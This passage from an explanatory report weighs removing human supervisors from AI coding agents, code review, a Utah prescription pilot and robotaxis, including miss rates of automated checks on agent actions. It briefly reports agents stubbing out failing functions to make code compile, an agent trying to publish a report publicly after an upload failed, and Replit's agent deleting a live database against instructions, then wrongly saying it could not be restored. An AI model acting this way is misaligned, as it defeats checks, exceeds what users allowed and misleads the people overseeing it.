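Each tester saw only one planted command, so Anthropic's average could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that a careful minority, one person in seven, reads everything. If that minority caught every dangerous command, they should have rejected about 16 of the 116 that the check missed, but testers rejected only six. Even the careful testers were apparently unreliable when a command was dangerous in a less obvious way.

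The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for an automated check to catch. In everyday work, agents often do something that is fine in itself but goes further than the user intended. In the spring, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions of this kind from its own staff's sessions, and it missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, so it may be no different from the 11% in the later test.

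In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request might seem to permit overwriting the project's shared history. Users reviewing an agent's actions should have the greatest advantage over the check on these errors, because only they know for certain what they meant, but testers working on someone else's project had little opportunity to use that advantage.

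When Anthropic described auto mode in the spring, it wrote that switching was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action, and that auto mode's check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it announced that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure, but it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These statements are consistent because the August comparison was with what an average user does, not with careful review.

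The costs assumed in the earlier example support the same advice. A reviewer who catches 60% of what the check misses prevents about 7 cents of harm per command, slightly less than the 8 cents the review costs. If a dangerous command would do $200,000 of damage to a production system, the same review prevents $1.32 of harm per command. A company should then pay for the review, provided the reviewer really does catch 60%.

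Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the test's artificial setting, but it covers only flagged sessions from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data, and an AI model graded the harm.

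Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, which could greatly affect the comparison. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 0.063% of all manual sessions would contain such harm, compared with 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Users also chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

Outside companies also tested parts of auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past the check. After Anthropic used the results to improve the check, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This is more independent evidence, but Apollo did not compare the check's performance with people's.

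The change to auto mode probably made work safer for the many users who had turned off approvals or clicked through them. This conclusion is fairly strong, because a user who approves every action doesn't stop any harmful ones. There is much less evidence about whether the change was safer for careful users, who also get auto mode unless they change the default.

### Fewer and better questions

Users seem to pay more attention when the question is worth their time. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes how it will do a task before changing anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rejection rate for permission prompts.

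A user sees one plan for the whole task, in ordinary language, instead of dozens of separate commands. Rejecting the plan is also easy because the agent hasn't done any work yet. But most rejections probably happen because the user wants something different, not because the plan is dangerous. The comparison suggests that people read plans. It doesn't show how often they catch dangerous ones, and nobody seems to have measured this by planting dangerous steps in plans.

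Plans also can't cover problems that arise later. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The original plan probably wouldn't have included this step, so having the user approve the plan would not have helped. The automated check stopped the upload. It would be sensible for the user to approve the plan and for software to check each action. Anthropic now offers something close to this, since the first option on the plan approval screen is normally to accept the plan and continue in auto mode.

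In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic called the stops "an important kind of oversight" and encouraged other developers to train their models to ask.

According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. This helps someone who has gone to bed. But many of the check's errors in the spring involved misjudging what the user had authorised, which a clarifying question could have settled. Anthropic has good evidence that people answered routine permission prompts badly, but it hasn't published comparable evidence for the agent's own questions, so its case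 for reducing those is weaker.

### Refusing when nobody answers

A developer can also remove a permission prompt by having the tool refuse the action automatically. Since September, Claude Code has given users two minutes to respond when an agent in auto mode attempts a particularly dangerous deletion. If the user doesn't answer, it denies the command so that the session can continue. In November, Anthropic added a setting that immediately denies any action that would otherwise require a permission prompt.

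OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) describes five kinds of request that users can control separately. If a user turns off prompts for one kind, Codex rejects those requests without asking.

This saves the supervisor's time without giving the agent more freedom. The drawback is unfinished work, which is usually much less harmful than a deleted database. It is the same choice as keeping a robotaxi stopped behind a school bus, except that a waiting agent does not block the road. A refusal can still cause trouble if the agent responds by trying something worse, as it did after the failed upload, so the next action needs checking too.

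### Defaults at Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor

Anthropic's competitors are also replacing human approval with automated review, but their starting points differ. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made an automated check the default for new users, according to *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* by Gomes and McPeak. OpenAI relies more on a sandbox, which sets technical limits on what the agent can reach. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the sandbox settings as of late August.

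| Product | How a new session starts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in the terminal or VS Code | An automated check reviews riskier actions | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, under Anthropic's HIPAA settings | The user approves most actions | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, started by a script | Refuses actions that need approval unless someone has allowed them in advance | Anthropic |
| Cowork, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Automatic approval | Anthropic |
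| Cowork, on Enterprise plans | Manual approval | Anthropic |
| Codex, August 2026 | Works freely in a sandbox with no network access | Vaughan |
| Cursor, for new users | An automated check reviews actions that its other rules don't cover | Gomes and McPeak |

Codex can read files anywhere on the computer, but by default it can write only in the project folder and a temporary folder, and it needs approval to go further. In April OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent gives or refuses this approval in place of the user. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and a mode with full access and little oversight. Anthropic's customers had faced much the same choice.

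With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. A type of job that used to stop 40 times would now stop about once in every five jobs. To operate other applications on the computer, Codex still has to ask a person for access to each one, according to OpenAI's documentation.

Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak compare the 4% with the roughly 40% of agents' actions that some business customers had previously seen blocked. The low rates make the check convenient, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses, because a check that blocked 4% of actions at random would interrupt people about as often. Cursor tested its check on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, but the article doesn't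 report what share of the dangerous actions it caught in either set.

A sandbox and an automated check reduce different parts of the risk. In the formula for keeping a supervisor, the check replaces a person's catch rate with its own, while a sandbox reduces the harm an error can do, whether or not anyone catches it. For example, an agent that can read a customer list but has no network connection cannot send the list to anyone. Removing that agent's permission prompts reduces safety only slightly, even if people would have answered them well.

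But the sandbox also prevents useful work. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious, since users have to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. When a user opens the sandbox to let an agent install a program or update a website, safety again depends on the person or program reviewing the agent's actions.

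## Human review of agents' work inside companies

When nobody approves an agent's individual commands, someone can still check the finished work. Software companies usually do this at the pull request, where a colleague reads the changed lines before they merge into the shared code. GitHub, which introduced pull requests in 2008, kept the merge button inactive until another developer had approved the change. In *Code review in the age of AI*, GitHub insisted that developers would always make the final decision.

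Code review used to keep up with output partly by luck. *Agentic Code Review*, by addyo, points out that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. But agents write code far faster than anyone can read it.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time. At the peak, the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

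The original program averaged about 48,700 lines a day. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, each day's work would take about 120 hours to read. The change that Sumner merged was larger still, adding just over a million lines, which would take one person 63 working weeks to read. Even someone reading ten times as fast would have needed 23 hours a day to keep up.

Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the two versions side by side. But reading 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day, he could have covered only 3.5% of the merged change in those 11 days.

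Other copies of Claude did most of the reviewing. After one copy wrote a piece of code, at least two more examined it. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections. Finally, the new program had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted any.

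Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching how the agents worked. At first they disrupted one another's files by running version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. One such correction can prevent hundreds of errors, so a supervisor who reads very little of the code may still be worth paying.

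### Errors that got through

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a debugging check. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version that users receive. The feature therefore worked when developers tested it in a debugging version but failed for some users. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

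A human reviewer would probably have missed many of these faults too, since the lines looked right. One known fault per 53,000 merged lines is a good result, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. But tests find only the failures someone thought to test for. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same mistakes.

The project also had two advantages that most work lacks. The old program showed the agents exactly what the new one should do, and its tests did not depend on the programming language, so they worked on both. An agent that writes a new billing system has no earlier version to match, and if it also writes the tests, it can make the same mistake in them as in the code.

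Anthropic started using the new version of Bun inside Claude Code in June. The programmer Simon Willison checked this by searching the installed program, and found the names of 563 Rust files (Willison, 2026). Users were therefore relying on code, most of which probably no one had read before it was merged. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch.

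### Companies that dropped human review

The web-hosting company Vercel used to require human approval for each of the about 400 weekly pull requests to its largest shared codebase. It then found that people had approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% within five minutes. Changes waited an average of 29 hours to merge. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) recounts how Vercel's engineers asked what such reviews were protecting against.

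Vercel now has an AI model sort code changes by risk. Changes to payments, security, stored data or infrastructure still need human review. Styling, documentation, tests and similar changes can merge with only the software's approval. Regardless of the model's assessment, a change to 100 or more files, or to a protected part of the code, always goes to a human. Each assessment costs about five cents, the same as six seconds of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour.

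Vercel introduced model approval in three steps. The model first labelled changes without affecting them, then showed engineers its reasons so they could object, and only then began approving changes. Before starting, the company decided it would end the experiment if engineers turned against it or had to undo changes more than three times as often as before.

Engineers later undid none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed. This is reasonable evidence that reviewing such changes achieved little. It does not prove that unreviewed changes were equally safe, because authors could still ask for a review and may have done so when they felt unsure. With so few failures, the true rate of undone changes without review could also be as high as 0.6%, compared with the 0.4% observed with review.

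The headline figure of 58% may count all changes that did not need a reviewer, including those reviewed voluntarily. According to the same article, 43% of low-risk changes received a voluntary review, which leaves 57% without one. The unreviewed share of all changes must be lower than that, unless the figures cover different periods.

Vercel's reviewers had more time for the risky changes.

| | Before | After |
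|---|---|---|
| Changes each reviewer handled per week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review of a large, high-risk change | 24.7 hours | 9 hours |
| Reviews that raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |
| High-risk changes that people approved with little or no scrutiny | 12.4% | 11.9% |

The rise in security concerns suggests that people review more carefully when they have less to read, though they may have used the model's warnings to decide where to look. The figures in the last row hardly changed. Vercel had one serious incident during the experiment, after a human reviewer approved a change that the model had marked as high-risk.

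The incident management company Rootly moved its main check to after code is merged. According to InfoQ (2026), it merges significant new features switched off, then turns them on first for its own team, then for a handful of customers, a tenth of customers and finally everyone. This limits the harm from an error if the error shows up early and the company can reverse it. A feature that slowly corrupts records could reach every customer before anyone noticed.

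Some teams have gone further than Vercel and let software approve any change. In *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer at the consultancy Atomic Object described a client team that requires only an AI tool's approval to merge code. In a later post, *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, the developer reported that team members lost track of one another's work and found it harder to help. This resembles Bainbridge's warning about automation, because people who stop reading the code gradually lose the knowledge they would need to supervise it. The developer still works under optional review, and finds it easier on a smaller team that shares an office.

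*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents are now capable enough for companies to drop human review entirely. Vercel's results support this for low-risk changes, but Vercel kept human reviewers for all other changes, so its experiment cannot show what would happen if people stopped reviewing those too.

### How much code nobody reads

The software vendor CodePulse analysed 802,979 merged pull requests from public GitHub projects in *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026). In 2025, developers merged 71% of their pull requests without another developer's approval, up from 68% the year before. Of the changes longer than 1,000 lines, 90% had no formal review, up from 83%.

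These figures do not measure how much agent-written code goes unread. They include code that people wrote, and many public projects have only one developer, who may have read every line before merging it. The 83% in 2024 also shows that large changes usually went without formal review before agents became common. Agents may have made this lack of review more consequential by producing more large changes.

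Some developers say they no longer read most of the code their agents write. Osmani quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who says he watches the code appear and sometimes looks at the important parts, but adds, "most code I don't read."

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that as developers adopted AI, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled and automated reviews came to outnumber human ones. If reviewers spent no more time in total, each code change received about half as much attention. Yet developers undid about the same share of changes as before.

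That steady rate may mean that the automated reviews made up for the lost human attention, or that human attention had never caught many faults. But if a team merges twice as many changes and the same share are faulty, users meet twice as many faults. The rate also leaves out faults that developers haven't noticed, because they undo only the changes they know are faulty.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

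Utah has tried to plan the removal of a human supervisor. On 6 January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Patients answer a chatbot's questions and pay $4. In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors check renewals afterwards, and in the third they check only random samples or cases the AI refers to them.

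Accounts of the threshold differ. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, says the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000. Axios' *Utah permits nation’s first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean many more checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10% sample rather than every case.

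If doctors found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one renewal in 83. After 1,000 more cases without an error, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. Reviewing a fixed number of cases is also useful only if bad results extend the review, just as bad results would have ended Vercel's experiment.

About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents, and doctors were still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

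Doctronic's doctors reviewed its AI's early results. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each case agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor also reviewed the case. The company publicly reports 97% agreement, counting every case in which either doctor agreed with the AI.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that journalists obtained, which show that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. That is more than 2% if the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed. The doctors were still catching problems, though patients did not necessarily come to harm, since in the first phase a doctor could stop a renewal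 before the pharmacy received it.

Doctors also considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients and save doctors' time, but the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the AI because doctors had checked a more cautious version. A company that loosens its system just before removing the reviewers should restart its count of reviewed cases.

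Once doctors step back, the AI will have to identify which cases need a doctor. Some drugs on the list are safe only with regular blood tests, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the system can access test results or doctors' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have. Robotaxis have the same problem when their software does not detect that it needs help.

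Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running but set up a working group with the board and began an independent review of Doctronic's data. State slides also list one drug that the pilot no longer covers.

Meanwhile the programme has grown. A second company, Legion, can renew some psychiatric drugs, with a doctor involved in the first 250 requests. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Mello, who considers most of the drugs Doctronic renews low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI quickly leads to much wider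 use. Vercel's categories could expand in the same way, since the company says they are not fixed.

In November Utah officials published a draft law that defines meaningful review. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not count:

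- reviewing only some of the outputs
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the whole form
- letting the AI's decision stand by default unless a clinician intervenes
- giving a clinician more outputs than anyone could judge properly, or too little time or information to judge them

Doctronic's later phases would not meet this definition, so the draft would allow them only under a special agreement with the state that includes regular audits. The last item on the list would also be a useful test outside medicine. For example, one engineer who has to review a million new lines of code has the authority to reject them but not enough time to judge whether to do so.

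### Oversight restored after failures

Some companies have restored limits or human supervisors after something went wrong. In March, the blogger Kao (2026) wrote that Amazon had banned unsupervised AI code after outages. Kao blamed the outages on a failure to invest in review as AI produced more code. An outage would have hurt Amazon's customers and sellers as well as Amazon. But a personal blog is weak evidence about the cause of another company's outages, so this case is not enough to establish that dropping review caused them or that any ban lasted.

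The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. This restored something like supervision, but only when a customer requests it. Customers had borne most of the harm, as poor service. Klarna still kept the automation, and by November 2025 it was crediting the assistant with the work of 853 agents.

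A more dramatic failure came in July 2025, when Replit's programming agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did, and the lasting harm to him was mainly lost time and worry.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases agents work on from the ones customers rely on. It also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Neither measure requires a Replit employee to watch the agent. Separate databases protect live data even when nobody is paying attention, and they cost no wages, so Replit has much less reason to remove them than it would a human reviewer.

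## Who pays when an unsupervised system fails

In the formula for keeping a supervisor, s is the share of the harm that the company pays for. Regulators, courts and insurers can raise that share, which gives a company a reason to keep a supervisor it would otherwise remove. So far they have put much more pressure on robotaxi companies than on companies that build or use AI agents.

### Permits

A robotaxi company in California needs the state's permission to remove its safety drivers. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) sets out the rules the department adopted on 28 April. A company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. For heavy trucks, each stage is 500,000 miles.

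A 50,000-mile stage is a low bar for cars. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car three times as dangerous would still have a better than even chance of finishing the stage without injuring anyone. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the "safety case", a structured argument that each company must now submit. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the department can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

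Under the old rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it did so to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, officials instead negotiated a voluntary agreement to halve the fleet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The department can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller service area. It can also require a company to put a person back in the car under certain conditions.

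A permit can be worth far more than the damages from a crash. Take the improved machine from the worked example, which makes one serious error every 10,000 hours. A supervisor who catches half of these errors is worth $10 an hour to society but only $2 to a firm that pays a fifth of the $200,000 harm. Now suppose that each uncaught error also has a probability p of costing the firm a permit worth V. The firm keeps the supervisor while

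e × c × (sH + pV) > w + d

If a permit is worth $100 million, a one-in-180 chance of losing it is enough to justify the supervisor's $30 cost, and the firm then pays three times what the supervisor is worth to society. But if regulators consider revocation too drastic to use, the chance of losing the permit is close to zero and the threat has hardly any effect. Smaller penalties reduce both problems because regulators can use them more often and they cost the firm less.

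AI agents have no equivalent. Anthropic did not need a permit to make auto mode the default.

### Damages when there is no driver

When a company removes the driver, it also loses someone who might share the blame for a crash. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla, so Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

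An empty robotaxi has no driver to take that two-thirds share. If the software causes a crash, the company should expect to bear most of the cost, which gives it a reason to keep an effective supervisor.

The injured person still has to prove the case. Against a human driver, showing that the driver ran a red light may be enough. Proving that software was defective can require engineers and access to the company's data, which would cost more than repairing a dented door. Companies will therefore probably pay for serious injuries more often than for minor damage. Some harm never leads to a claim, such as the time fire crews lose to a stopped robotaxi. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" robotaxis.

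Liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay. California therefore requires a company to prove it can cover damages, through insurance, its own funds or a bond. State law sets the amount at $5 million, less than the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise paid the woman its car dragged. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, could pay several times that, but a start-up might not be able to.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to keep a supervisor, because the insurer pays for crashes. The incentive remains only if the insurer charges more for a worse safety record or requires specific precautions.

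### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They reported 927 crashes in the year before the California committee's June 2026 hearing. The Trump administration kept the programme but revised the order behind it. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports criticised the revised order for no longer requiring some reports and doing little about crashes that companies fail to report. NHTSA has since sought a three-year extension.

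Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as a count of crashes. In January 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, a bill that would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stops. California's new rules already require companies with permits there to report mileage, but that data cannot show how Tesla's cars perform in Texas.

California no longer requires "disengagement" reports, which recorded how often a car left autonomous mode, including when a safety driver took over as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A good argument for the change is that a company wanting a low count may discourage its drivers from intervening, as Uber's targets may have done. Companies now report the cases in which a test driver takes over because the system has failed.

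The new reports still leave out most remote assistance. A company must report an "immobilization" when a car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, at the scene or remotely. A stop does not seem to count if the car waits five minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on by itself. Many of the nearly 1,600 long stops during the San Francisco blackout might therefore not have counted. The reports also leave out the request rate and the intervention rate, which companies refused to give Senator Markey.

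Police can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must send it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the department a copy. A human driver who illegally passes a school bus would be fined, but according to the committee's paper, the notice carries no set penalty and it is unclear what the department will do with it.

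### Duties of remote staff

California originally proposed requiring a special permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The final rules require the permit only for remote drivers, while assistants need an ordinary driving licence. The department told the committee that a foreign licence is valid, so Waymo can keep using its staff in the Philippines.

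California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the last draft published for comment, requires assistants to have training for each type of request they handle and to be able to stop the car and follow instructions from emergency crews. A company must also describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs. The draft sets no minimum, so a company can choose its own ratio as long as it explains its method.

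The rules also barely cover fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. California's taxi drivers also have a limit on their hours, but remote drivers of robotaxis do not.

The limits on emergency response are stricter. Remote staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This rule is clearly a response to the case of a San Francisco dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. When officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave. But the 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars, so a company could meet it with a few people on the phones while hundreds of cars waited for help.

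Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving makes human supervision part of its definition of driverless operation. It requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres the car proposes. If the car stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures. The law does not require the supervisor to watch continuously, so they can supervise on request. A 2022 ordinance called for a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, which makes each supervisor more expensive than a California assistant with a driving licence.

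German law also requires the vehicle's keeper to buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor. The insurance protects the supervisor financially if someone blames them for a crash and ensures that the victim has someone to claim from.

A bill in the District of Columbia would go further than California has. A revised version from November would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set the ratio of operators to vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). As with China's minimum, a fixed ratio would be easy to enforce but could soon become outdated, because one operator may be able to oversee sixty cars that rarely need help more safely than ten that need it constantly.

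### Federal action since March 2026

In March, Senator Markey promised a bill on remote assistance. According to his office (2026), it would set reporting requirements and standards for the location, qualifications and network delays of remote staff. The bill does not seem to have appeared by early December.

The most detailed federal proposal on remote staff concerns trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) summarise this proposal, the BUILD America 250 Act, in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite the title, only a House committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2. It would require a person on board when a self-driving vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would have to be in the United States and hold a commercial licence, and time spent monitoring a truck would count towards their driving hours. An advisory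 committee would recommend how many trucks one person could safely be responsible for.

These duties would apply to remote assistants only if they performed part of the driving. A company could avoid many of these duties by having its staff answer questions instead of steering, even if a wrong answer could be as dangerous as a steering error.

The full House never voted on the bill. After the November elections, Davis (2026) reported in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that a vote was unlikely before the new Congress. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, wants to use the bill as a starting point in 2027. Davis, whose organisation campaigns for safer streets and public transport, would rather abandon it.

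Other bills could help or hinder supervision. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, July 2026). The SELF DRIVE Act would create federal safety standards but override state laws on self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could weaken the permits California uses to influence when a company removes its drivers.

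NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finalise binding "behavioral competencies" for autonomous cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He also objected to leaving emergency crews to move stopped cars, since the crews do not bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off".

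Testing whether a car stops for school buses could prevent more harm than a rule about who assists it remotely. But the tests do not exist yet, and a car that passes them all can still encounter a situation the testers did not expect. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017, including on remote assistance.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Developers of AI agents use their contracts to leave most of the risk with users. OpenAI tells users in its terms to evaluate its models' output, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it. Anthropic's consumer terms include a similar warning that also covers actions its services take. In the versions in force in 2025, both companies capped their liability to an individual user at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever was greater.

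Suppose someone who has paid $120 for six months of access loses a database worth $200,000. If the terms limit the developer's liability to $120 and the courts uphold that limit, the developer would pay at most 0.06% of the loss. The developer may still lose customers and its reputation, and large businesses can negotiate better terms. But the standard terms still treat the user as the supervisor, even when the product no longer requires the user's approval for most actions.

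A company that deploys an AI system usually cannot use its contract with the developer as a defence against its own customers' claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice, but the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to an agent that changes a booking itself.

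Liability for a system's failures gives the deployer a reason to consider the harm when deciding whether to pay a reviewer. That reason is weak when each customer loses a few hundred dollars, because most people will not sue over that amount.

Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A deployer whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for more of the harm itself, so it gains more from human review. But a small company might go bankrupt after a large loss, and then the exclusion mainly hurts the company's victims. Robotaxi companies in California have to prove they can pay for harm they cause, but most deployers of AI agents do not.

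Mandatory incident reporting for AI is also limited. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Neither law would normally cover a programming agent that deletes a company's database, though a leak of personal data could trigger separate reporting rules. Researchers have begun to calculate incident rates for robotaxis, but without reports of such incidents, nobody can do the same for agents working with and without human approval.

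### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to choose between job applicants, banks use to assess credit, and police use in certain investigations. An ordinary programming agent is not high-risk, but an agent that rejects job applications could be. The article mostly doesn't cover self-driving cars because the EU regulates vehicles separately.

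The developer has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate to the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or ignore or reverse its output
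- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. So as of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet prevent any deployer from removing a supervisor.

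### Supervisors in name only

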